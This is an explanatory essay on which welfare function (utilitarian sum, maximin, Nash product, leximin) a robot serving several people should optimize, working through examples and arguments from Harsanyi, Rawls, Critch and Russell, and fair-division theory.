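# Which Welfare Function Should a Robot Serving Several People Optimize?

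## The problem of one robot serving several people

A robot that helps more than one person has to divide something among them, such as its time, its attention, places in its queue or the goods it carries. When there is too little for everyone, any plan favors somebody. Economists and philosophers rank such plans with a welfare function, a rule that combines how much each person benefits into a single score. Several welfare functions have serious defenders, and a robot's best plan in the same situation can be quite different depending on which function it uses.

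*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a factory robot that brings parts to two workers assembling an engine, one experienced and fast, the other inexperienced and slow. If only the number of finished engines matters, the robot should bring most of the parts to the fast worker, which leaves the slow one idle. The robot doesn't know at first who is fast, so early on it must give parts to both workers and learn by watching them.

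In a care home, the scarce resource is more often time. One resident interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) thought it fair to the others if the robot helped someone else during a therapy session instead of waiting for it to end, though the person in the session might disagree. Attention can also be scarce, since a robot talking with a group can look at only one face at a time. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, counts gaze direction among the resources a robot distributes, alongside material ones such as tools. Claure also notes that the algorithms in better-known fairness disputes, such as those for loans or university admissions, decide once per applicant, while a robot keeps deciding. Slightly favoring one person can therefore add up over a day, but the robot also has later chances to make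 up for it.

Even the order in which a robot helps people needs a justification. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) considers a hotel robot that must choose which of two guests to assist first. It cautions that the choice implies one guest deserves help more, which is a problem unless there is a reason for it, such as a disability.

### Where robots do this now

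Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of sales figures and trials. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). That figure counts robots rather than the people they serve, and many of the robots move materials and serve no one in particular. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts transport and logistics at 117,500 units. Hospitality robots come second in that report. They are mostly used for guidance, public information and telepresence, and they deal with one stranger after another.

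Robots are being used or tested in settings where one robot may serve several people. Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes on a tray in a trial at a hospital in Nagoya. 深圳新闻网's *智能机器人“化身”养老护理员* (2026) reports that a social welfare center in Shenzhen has given a robot a staff number and the role of elder-care worker. Its duties include rounds, deliveries and spoken companionship. The smallest version of the problem is a household of two. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is piloting in the New Hampshire apartment of a couple who both have disabilities. It leads the husband, who has dementia, through his exercises and prompts him to eat and drink.

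Current AI models serve groups less well than individuals. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 14 models in control of a simulated household robot and scored them on 750 short episodes. Every model did worst in the set about managing several people at once. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of those episodes, compared with 92% in the household where it did best. These results measure competence and don't settle which welfare function a robot should use. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, but a welfare function is useful when two outcomes are both defensible.

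### Shares and utilities

A person's *share* is the amount of minutes, turns, glances or goods the robot gives them, while their *utility* is a number for how much they benefit from what the robot does.

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward can make twelve trips in a morning for two patients. One can walk, so each trip saves her a two-minute errand. The other cannot, so each trip saves him a ten-minute wait for a nurse. If the robot divides the trips equally, making six for each patient, it saves her 12 minutes and him 60. If utility is measured in minutes saved, the robot must make ten trips for her and two for him to equalize their utilities, which saves each of them 20 minutes.

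So a rule of equal benefit would send the robot mostly to the patient who can walk, and few nurses would call that fair. Part of the problem is that counting the minutes the robot saves ignores that the second patient was worse off before it arrived. Before applying any welfare function, whoever defines the utilities has to decide whether they measure only what the robot adds or how well off each person is overall.

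Output is another quantity that is easy to confuse with utility. In the algorithm of Claure and colleagues, the robot estimates each worker's skill, meaning how much the team gains when that worker gets the parts, and fairness requires the robot to select each worker at a minimum rate. The algorithm therefore optimizes output subject to a constraint on shares, without considering how much each worker personally benefits from receiving parts.

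### Welfare functions

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the utilities of n people. Three welfare functions come up constantly:

- The sum, or utilitarian objective: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- The minimum, or maximin: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)
- The product, or Nash welfare: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

For a fixed group of n people, the average utility ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. Similarly, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) ranks them the same way as the product, as does the sum of the logarithms when all utilities are positive. Papers use these equivalent forms interchangeably. Technical papers also call maximin "egalitarian" welfare, which can mislead because maximizing the lowest utility is not the same as giving everyone an equal split.

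*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies how a program can learn by trial and error to serve several users. It gives a simple example in which welfare functions disagree. One plan gives two users utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first plan has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 0) and the higher product (16 against 0).

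The minimum and the product agree there, but they need not. With three plans to choose from, all three rules can part ways:

| Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| (8, 5) | 13 | 40 | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 36 | 6 |

The sum puts the first plan on top, the product the second, and the minimum the third.

All three rules belong to one family, the power means, with a single parameter p:

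M_p = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which gives the Nash ranking, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. (Fan and colleagues print the formula with the 1/n outside the root. This doesn't change the ranking for a fixed group and a fixed p, but the formula no longer approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.) Lowering p makes low utilities matter more. In the table, (8, 5) scores about 6.2 at p = −1, above the equal plan's 6, but at p = −2 it scores 5.996, just below the equal plan. Choosing p therefore sets precisely how much loss to the better-off person a gain to the worse-off person can justify. When p is 0 or below, the formula requires positive utilities.

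Two related rules are also common. *Leximin* maximizes the lowest utility, breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. *Rank-weighted* welfare, also called generalized Gini welfare, is a weighted sum in which lower utilities get larger weights. For example, with a weight of 2 on the lower utility and 1 on the higher, (8, 5) scores 2 × 5 + 8 = 18.

None of these is a neutral default. Even the plain sum gives everyone equal weight, and Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that equal weights are already a judgment about how benefits should be distributed. Someone must also decide beforehand whose utilities to include. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish an AI system that pursues its operator's goals from one that considers the welfare of everyone it affects. A factory owner who wants engines may have only the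 first in mind.

### Three conditions on a welfare function

One way to choose among formulas is to ask what any acceptable one must do. The theory of fair division supplies some standard conditions.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Moving from (4, 4) to (6, 4) is a Pareto improvement that raises the sum from 8 to 10 and the product from 16 to 24. The minimum stays at 4, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, a problem leximin is largely meant to fix. The product has a similar problem when someone gets 0, since (4, 0) and (6, 0) both score 0.

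Pareto optimality rules out little besides waste. Giving everything to one person can be Pareto optimal, since any change would harm that person. Rosenfeld and Xu therefore split the planner's task into efficiency, which means reaching some Pareto optimal outcome, and equity, which means choosing among those outcomes.

*Symmetry* between people requires that the score stay the same when two people swap utilities, so (7, 3) and (3, 7) must score the same. This rules out extra weight for a named person or group, such as favoring Ana because she is Ana, but allows extra weight for whoever has the lowest utility, because that weight moves when people swap utilities. Symmetry does not require equality. The sum is symmetric, yet it ranks (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally and both above (4, 4).

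The *Pigou–Dalton principle* is the first condition that favors equality. It holds that transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare, provided that the transfer does not reverse their order. For example, transferring 2 units from the first person to the second changes (8, 2) to (6, 4). The product rises from 16 to 24 and the minimum from 2 to 4, but the sum stays at 10, so the utilitarian objective fails the condition. Fan and colleagues note that every power mean with p below 1 satisfies the principle.

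Their version of the principle is a little broader because it also covers transfers that reverse who has more, as long as the gap shrinks. For example, moving 5 units from the first person to the second turns (8, 2) into (3, 7). This difference doesn't matter for a symmetric rule, because (3, 7) scores the same as (7, 3), which a transfer of 1 unit would have produced without reversing the order.

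A more serious limit is that the principle applies only to transfers in which the worse-off person gains exactly what the better-off person loses. A robot transfers minutes or parts, which are rarely worth the same to both people.

### Ana, Ben and Cem

For example, a robot might have 60 minutes to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana gains 3 units of utility per minute and Ben gains 1. If Ana gets *a* minutes and Ben gets *b*, their utilities are 3*a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* at most 60.

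Thirty minutes each gives Ana 90 units and Ben 30. Moving one minute from Ana to Ben would then take 3 units from her and give him 1. This is not a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so the Pigou–Dalton principle alone can't rank the two splits. Every split that uses the full hour is Pareto optimal, even one that gives all 60 minutes to Ana or all 60 to Ben, because the robot can give one of them more time only by taking it from the other. The choice among these splits therefore depends entirely on the welfare function.

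In a second version, Cem joins them. He gains 1 unit per minute, like Ben, but only up to 20 units. He might, for example, need help with only one meal. Some plans now waste the robot's time. If it spends 30 minutes with Cem, he gains nothing from the last ten, and moving them to Ana would add 30 units without reducing anyone else's gain. An equal split of 20 minutes each gives Ana 60 units, Ben 20, and Cem his limit of 20.

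People who would settle such cases differently disagree on four questions. One is whether the figures 3 and 1 can be meaningfully compared. The example assumes that a unit for Ana is as large as a unit for Ben, but a real robot would have only behavior, requests or questionnaires as evidence. Some welfare functions depend on that comparison much more than others.

Whether a robot treats people fairly also depends on the period over which we judge it. Fan and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant for a household whose members like different desserts. Whether this week's choice is fair depends on who got their favorite last week. Similarly, spending an hour entirely on Ana may be fair if the next hour goes to Ben.

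A third question is how much of its total the group should give up for a more even result. Whatever the current split, each minute the robot gives to Ben instead of Ana lowers the total by 2 units. The loss is smaller in some settings, and its size is partly an empirical question.

The fourth is whether the people concerned will accept the division. Claure and colleagues raised this as a practical worry about the slow worker in the factory. A robot that gives one teammate more may seem unfair and lose the other's trust, and the team must still be willing to work together after the engine is finished.

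## Maximizing the total benefit

Under the utilitarian objective, the robot should spend the whole hour with Ana, because each minute is worth 2 units more with her than with Ben. Ana's utility is then 180 and Ben's is 0. Adding Cem does not change the solution, because a minute with him is worth no more than a minute with Ben.

A utilitarian wouldn't call this favoritism, because each unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Ana gets the hour only because the robot can do more good for her. If Ben gained 3 units per minute and Ana 1, he would get it. To equalize the benefits, the robot would spend 15 minutes on Ana and 45 on Ben, leaving each with 45 units. Compared with the utilitarian plan, Ben gains 45 units and Ana loses 135. Anyone who thinks this is an improvement must explain why a unit for Ana matters less than a third as much as a unit for Ben.

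The early utilitarians said little about why benefits should be added. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no argument for summing in his work and notes that Mill wasn't even explicit about summing. The economist John Harsanyi supplied arguments for it in the 1950s.

### Harsanyi's theorem

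Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from assumptions about risk. They concern *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the premises roughly as follows:

- What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory. That is, we can number the outcomes so that the better prospect for that person is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
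- What is good overall also obeys expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is *ex ante Pareto*, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how things will turn out.

From these premises it follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

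Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people needs little more than coin flips. Set each person's utility at 0 for no help and 1 for the best possible help. Let W(x, y) be the overall score when Ana gets help worth x to her and Ben gets help worth y to him, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads means that both get their help and tails means that neither does. In the other, heads means that only Ana gets hers and tails means that only Ben gets his. Each person has an even chance of being helped in both cases, so the two flips are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben. By ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall:

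½W(x, y) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y)

Therefore W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y), and the score splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben. For Ana, help worth x is exactly as good as a probability x of the best help. Ben gets nothing either way, so W(x, 0) = x · W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the score is a weighted sum of x and y.

An egalitarian will object to the comparison of the coin flips, because the first always leaves Ana and Ben equal while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who values equality in itself can prefer the first flip even though neither person has a reason to, and Greaves counts this as a principled ground for rejecting ex ante Pareto. Other critics accept ex ante Pareto but deny that the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. Their conclusions may still be close to Harsanyi's, because McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas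 (2020) proved a similar, broadly utilitarian theorem that doesn't require expected utility theory.

Harsanyi also assumed, without saying so, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for the other. The assumption fails when a robot has only a single hour and can't give both Ana and Ben its best help. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, since an ethical theory should also rank situations that never arise. Other proofs do without the assumption, but then the weights are no longer unique.

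The best plan depends on the weights. If Ben's weight is more than three times Ana's, the robot spends the whole hour with him. If it is exactly three times hers, every split of the hour is equally good. No choice of weights makes a compromise the single best plan. Harsanyi needs a further principle of impartiality to get equal weights. This principle is the symmetry condition applied to well-being, and it only makes sense if we can compare well-being between people.

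### An equal chance of being anyone

In his other argument, Harsanyi imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place and would also have that person's tastes. If the observer maximizes expected utility, they will choose the plan with the highest average utility. With an even chance of being Ana or Ben, the observer's expected utility is ½ × 180 + ½ × 0 = 90 if Ana gets the whole hour, compared with 60 for equal time and 45 for equal benefit.

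Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, identifies three assumptions in this argument: the observer assigns equal probability to occupying each place, everyone agrees on the utilities, and a rational person maximizes expected utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but denied that people in it could assign probabilities, and reached a conclusion much closer to maximin. Buchak instead questions the third assumption, arguing that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In one of her examples, a benefit with probability p gets a weight of only p².

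When the observer is equally likely to end up in either place, that rule gives the worse place a weight of ¾ and the better place ¼. Giving Ana the whole hour is worth ¼ × 180 = 45. Equal time is worth ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 90 = 45, and equal benefit is also worth 45, so this observer is indifferent among the three plans. A slightly more cautious observer would equalize the benefits, and a slightly less cautious one would give Ana the whole hour. The argument for the sum depends on exactly how much caution is rational.

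Harsanyi could reply that his utilities already reflect ordinary caution, because he derives them from how people rank risky prospects. But this reply is open to the best-known objection to his project.

### Is it a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because its utilities are whatever numbers represent the ranking of prospects and need not measure welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the utilities add to about 3.2. Harsanyi's sum then ranks the equal outcome higher, although total welfare is 10 in both. This sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it expresses *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient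 is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point. The gap closes only if utility rises in a straight line with welfare, which means that an even chance of double your welfare or none is as good for you as keeping what you have. The philosopher John Broome, who has defended Harsanyi's approach, concedes that this looks implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for it, arguing that impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in welfare, and that neutrality stands out among the candidates because it is symmetrical. This seems a weak reason to accept the claim about the gamble.

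Greaves replies that the dispute is largely about words, and compares it to asking whether one box is twice as big as another. We can see which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. If "twice as much welfare" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, Harsanyi was free to give it a precise meaning, and under that meaning the theorem does support utilitarianism. Greaves holds only tentatively that it was unsettled, and Sen thought he could judge the size of welfare differences by introspection, without reference to gambles.

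Even if Greaves is right, the theorem supports adding up only utilities that represent how people rank risky prospects, not minutes saved, tasks completed or satisfaction scores, which are easier for a robot to record. If Ana's 3 units are three minutes saved, the case for giving her the hour needs a separate argument that a saved minute is equally good for everyone.

### Sums and reinforcement learning

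The sum is also practical, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximize it. These algorithms look for the actions that bring the most reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, a designer can add Ana's and Ben's rewards at each step and give the algorithm the total. As Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, people who discount the future equally can be merged into one by summing their rewards. If each person has a fixed weight, the designer only has to multiply their rewards by it before adding.

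The expected sum of people's utilities equals the sum of their expected utilities, but the same is not generally true of the product. Suppose a robot flips a fair coin to choose between giving two people utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The sum is 10 however the coin lands, and the two average utilities also add up to 10. The product is 0 however the coin lands, but the product of the average utilities is 5 × 5 = 25.

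A robot maximizing the sum also doesn't need to remember who has received what. Suppose Ana has gained 8 units so far and Ben 2. One more unit would raise the product by 8 if it went to Ben but by only 2 if it went to Ana, so a robot maximizing the product needs to know those totals. Either unit would raise the sum by 1. But a robot that ignores past help will keep helping Ana for as long as she gains more per hour than Ben.

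### The separateness of persons

Ben could go without help indefinitely, because a minute spent helping him counts for no more however long he has waited. The standard diagnosis comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is often sensible for one person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person receives the gain. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. Here Ana gets the benefit when Ben loses his help, so the total of 180 does not compensate him for his 0.

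Harsanyi's defenders can say that his theorem doesn't treat the group as one large person. The overall ranking depends only on what is good for each individual, and Harsanyi explicitly excluded any separate interests of the state. I think this is a fair answer to the objection that summing must assume a fictional group mind, but it doesn't help Ben, who still gets nothing even though his interests have a positive weight in the sum.

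The objection matters less if the roles change. Suppose a coin flip each morning decides which of them gains 3 units per minute that day. A robot that always helps the person who gains more gives each of them 180 units on half the days and 0 on the rest, an average of 90. Equal time would give each an average of 60. Both do better when the robot maximizes the sum, so Ben has a self-interested reason to accept the days when he gets nothing. He has no such reason if he always gains less, perhaps because of a disability.

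### Diminishing returns

Utilitarians also reply that benefits level off in practice. The first minutes of help usually matter most, so a robot that maximizes the sum will move on to Ben once it has met Ana's most pressing needs.

To test this, let *a* minutes give Ana 3√*a* units and *b* minutes give Ben √*b*. The sum is highest when one more minute would add the same amount for either person:

3 / (2√*a*) = 1 / (2√*b*), so *a* = 9*b*

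With 60 minutes in all, Ana gets 54 and Ben gets 6. Her utility is about 22.0 and his is about 2.4, for a total of 24.5. The total would be 23.2 if she got the whole hour and 21.9 if they split it equally.

Ben now gets some time, but Ana still gets nine times as much time and nine times as much benefit. The imbalance grows quickly with the difference between them. If Ana's benefit were 10√*a*, she would get a hundred times as much time as Ben, who would be left with about 36 seconds. The square root guarantees everyone some time because it is infinitely steep at zero. With a different curve, if Ben's first minute had only a modest value, he could again get nothing. Diminishing returns favor an equal split between people who benefit alike, but they don't protect someone who benefits less from each minute.

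### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights can fail when people disagree about them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

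Suppose Alice and Bob agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, more than the 20 from sharing. But a robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this bet. Whatever the color, it halves the cake if the weights are fairly even and gives all of it to the same person if they are uneven enough.

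Critch and Russell proved that a robot following a Pareto optimal plan must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Bob did. If the cake is red, their weights shift to 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores 20. When people share the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

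Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this in a small simulated grid with a separate goal for each of two people. The first person believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves would fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the program first headed for the second person's goal. It turned toward the first person's goal after eight successes, a result about six times as likely under the first person's beliefs as under the second's. In a world where moves could fail, a single failure reduced the first person's weight to zero, because that person had considered failure impossible.

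Desai and colleagues also estimated what the second person, who lost out, would expect at each step, and found that those expectations fell sharply once the program changed direction. They acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The cake bet has a more basic problem. Whatever the color, one person gets 30 units and the other gets 0, while sharing would have produced 40 in total. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree, and they can't both be right. Greaves cites an argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On that view, the robot should use the best available evidence and halve the cake. Shifting weights would be especially hard to defend in a home where one person has dementia, since that person could lose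 help for making worse predictions.

### When some people are more patient

People can also agree on the facts and differ in how much they care about later benefits. Bahmani and colleagues give the example of two hotel owners, again called Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. They can expand at a one-time cost of $1 million each and earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice values each year at two-thirds of the year before, and Bob at one-third. In millions of dollars, discounted to the present, the plans compare as follows:

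| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Expand after one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Expand after two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Expand after three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand the hotel at once and Bob never would, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. The hotel looks the same in each of those years, so a plan based only on its current state can't specify when to expand. The robot therefore has to keep track of time, and the sum loses one of its practical advantages. The loss is manageable, since Bahmani and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that works as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together.

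The effect on Bob, the less patient person, is harder to dismiss. His discounted stake halves each year relative to Alice's, so his objections soon count for very little. Bahmani and colleagues proved that the best plan eventually follows the most patient person's wishes and uses the others' only to break ties. In a care home, the least patient person might be a resident who doesn't expect to live long.

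## Putting the worst-off person first

Maximizing the sum leaves Ben with nothing because he gains less from each minute. Another group of views gives his interests extra weight because he is behind. Maximin ranks outcomes by the lowest utility alone, and leximin breaks ties by comparing the next lowest, and so on. Graded versions count everyone's utility but give more weight to people who have less.

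In the two-person example, moving time from Ana to Ben raises the minimum benefit as long as she is ahead of him. Under maximin, the robot therefore chooses the equal-benefit plan, in which Ana gets 15 minutes, Ben gets 45, and each receives 45 units of benefit. The total is 90 units, half of what the robot could produce by spending all its time with Ana.

### Rawls's difference principle

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off comes from Rawls. His *difference principle* permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over this principle, and it covers the distribution of "primary goods" such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, rather than utility. Applying it to Ana's and Ben's units is therefore already a loose use of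 the principle.

Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. According to Buchak, Rawls gave three conditions under which these people would choose the option whose worst outcome is best: they can't assign probabilities to the places they might occupy, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the other options could leave them far below that minimum.

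These conditions are more plausible for someone choosing a constitution than for someone planning a robot's hour. When the robot serves only Ana and Ben, the planner can easily assign each place a probability of one half. Whether the alternative is disastrous depends on the task. The case for the cautious plan is strong if Ben's 0 means that he gets no lunch, but much weaker if he only misses a chat.

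Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin is a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty. Someone in New York who followed it would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He argued that refusing to use probabilities does not avoid this problem, since a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain.

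Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty and maximin as a criterion of fair distribution "two very different things", and offered reasons for the second that don't rely on the first. Philosophers still argue about what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Gustafsson argued that they would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, replied that his models rely on the assumption that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favor of utilitarianism.

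Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. He thought that if society puts Ana first because she would benefit more, it treats Ben as a means. Harsanyi found this argument forced. Denying Ben something he had no prior right to doesn't use him for anyone's purposes, and if it did, giving Ben absolute priority would use Ana in the same way.

In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) seeks a justification that can be given to each person. It would consider whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been, which Otsuka thinks both Rawls and the utilitarians neglect. In the robot's case that comparison seems to favor Ana, because under equal benefit she is 135 units below the most she could have had, while Ben is only 15 below his best.

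### Where the principle applies

Rawls proposed the difference principle for the *basic structure* of society, meaning how major institutions such as the constitution, property law and the economy fit together, not for every small allocation. In his 1974 paper he wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and isn't meant to settle how a doctor should treat patients. The choices a robot makes on its rounds of a ward are much closer to a doctor's treatment decisions than to the design of a constitution.

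In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) identifies two grounds for applying Rawls's principles to a practice. One is that, without regulation, many separate choices would add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. The other is that the practice profoundly affects people's life chances. Gabriel argues that both grounds now apply to AI systems used to decide on welfare benefits or loans, but finds the case inconclusive for AI outside major institutions.

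Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, goes further and applies the principles to every organization that provides or deploys AI, while noting that Rawls's statements about the basic structure partly contradict one another. On Gabriel's grounds, the principles might well apply to a national program that decides which households get a care robot, but they probably don't apply to one robot's choice between Ana and Ben. A designer who wants that robot to use maximin therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on Rawls's.

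### From maximin to leximin

When Cem joins the group, the lowest utility can't exceed 20, because that is the most he can gain. Any plan that gives everyone at least 20 units is therefore optimal under maximin. One such plan gives Ana, Ben and Cem exactly 20 units each. Ana needs less than 7 minutes to reach 20 units and the others need 20 minutes each, so the robot stands idle for more than 13 minutes. Spending those minutes with Ana would raise her utility to 60 and leave the others at 20. That is a Pareto improvement, yet maximin ranks the two plans equally.

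Leximin breaks the tie. The plan (60, 20, 20) beats (20, 20, 20) because its third-lowest utility is higher. But (30, 30, 20) beats both because its second-lowest utility is 30 rather than 20. The robot produces this last plan's utilities by spending 10 minutes with Ana, 30 with Ben and 20 with Cem.

This fixes maximin's failure in every case. A Pareto improvement lowers nobody's utility and raises at least one person's, so if we sort the utilities from lowest to highest, no entry falls and at least one rises. Leximin therefore always ranks the change as better. However, it doesn't factor in total utility, which is 80 in the plan it chooses and 100 in (60, 20, 20).

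Endriss (2010) observes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that most rankings of this kind come from a function that gives each outcome a single score. Leximin is an exception if utilities can be any real numbers. With two people, the function would have to score (*m*, *m* + 2) above (*m*, *m* + 1) for every possible minimum *m*, and the gaps between these scores could not overlap for different minimums. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

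In practice, a robot compares a limited number of plans, so a weighted sum of utilities can reproduce leximin if the weights fall steeply enough from the worst-off person to the best-off. For example, if three people's utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 100, weights of 10,201 on the lowest, 101 on the middle and 1 on the highest rank plans exactly as leximin does.

A robot can also find the leximin plan by solving a series of maximin problems:

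1. Find the highest level that everyone can reach together. Here it is 20.
2. Find who is stuck at that level. With the others at 20 or more, Ana could reach 60 and Ben about 33, but Cem can't rise above 20.
3. Fix the stuck person's utility and maximize the minimum among the rest. With Cem at 20, Ana and Ben can both reach 30.
4. Repeat until everyone is stuck. Neither Ana nor Ben can now rise unless the other falls, so the robot stops.

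The second step is easy to overlook. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) points out that one maximin solution gives the minimum value but doesn't show who has to stay at it. A program that found (20, 20, 20) and fixed everyone at 20 would leave the robot idle.

Fixing particular people's utilities works when the robot can divide its time finely, but it can fail when help comes in indivisible units. Suppose the only plans are (1, 5) and (4, 1). Both have a minimum of 1, but for different people. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) describes a procedure, adapted from work by Ogryczak and Śliwiński, that fixes utility levels instead. It maximizes the lowest utility, whoever has it, then maximizes the second lowest while holding the lowest at its level, and so on. Here it selects (1, 5), because the second-lowest utility is 5 rather than 4.

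A lottery is another way to handle indivisible help. If the robot had to spend the whole hour with one person, it could choose Ana with probability ¼ and Ben with probability ¾, so that each would expect 45 units. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) applies leximin to such expected utilities and reduces the search for the best lottery to problems of maximizing a sum, so software built for the utilitarian objective can also be used for leximin.

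### The condition behind leximin

Leximin follows from a stronger relative of the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose that two plans differ only in how they treat two people, and that the same person is worse off in both. According to *Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond, the plan that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good overall. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) gives the formal version. If plan x gives persons i and j utilities xᵢ and xⱼ, plan y gives them yᵢ and yⱼ, and everyone else is unaffected, then

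yⱼ > xⱼ > xᵢ > yᵢ implies that x is at least as good as y.

Unlike the Pigou–Dalton principle, Hammond equity doesn't limit how much the better-off person loses. It therefore favors moving a minute from Ana to Ben when she has 90 units and he has 30, even though she loses three times what he gains.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies a strict version of this condition, on which the plan better for the worse-off person is better overall, together with three others. Every Pareto improvement must be better, people must be interchangeable, and the comparison of two plans must depend only on people's utilities in those plans. They credit the argument to Hammond.

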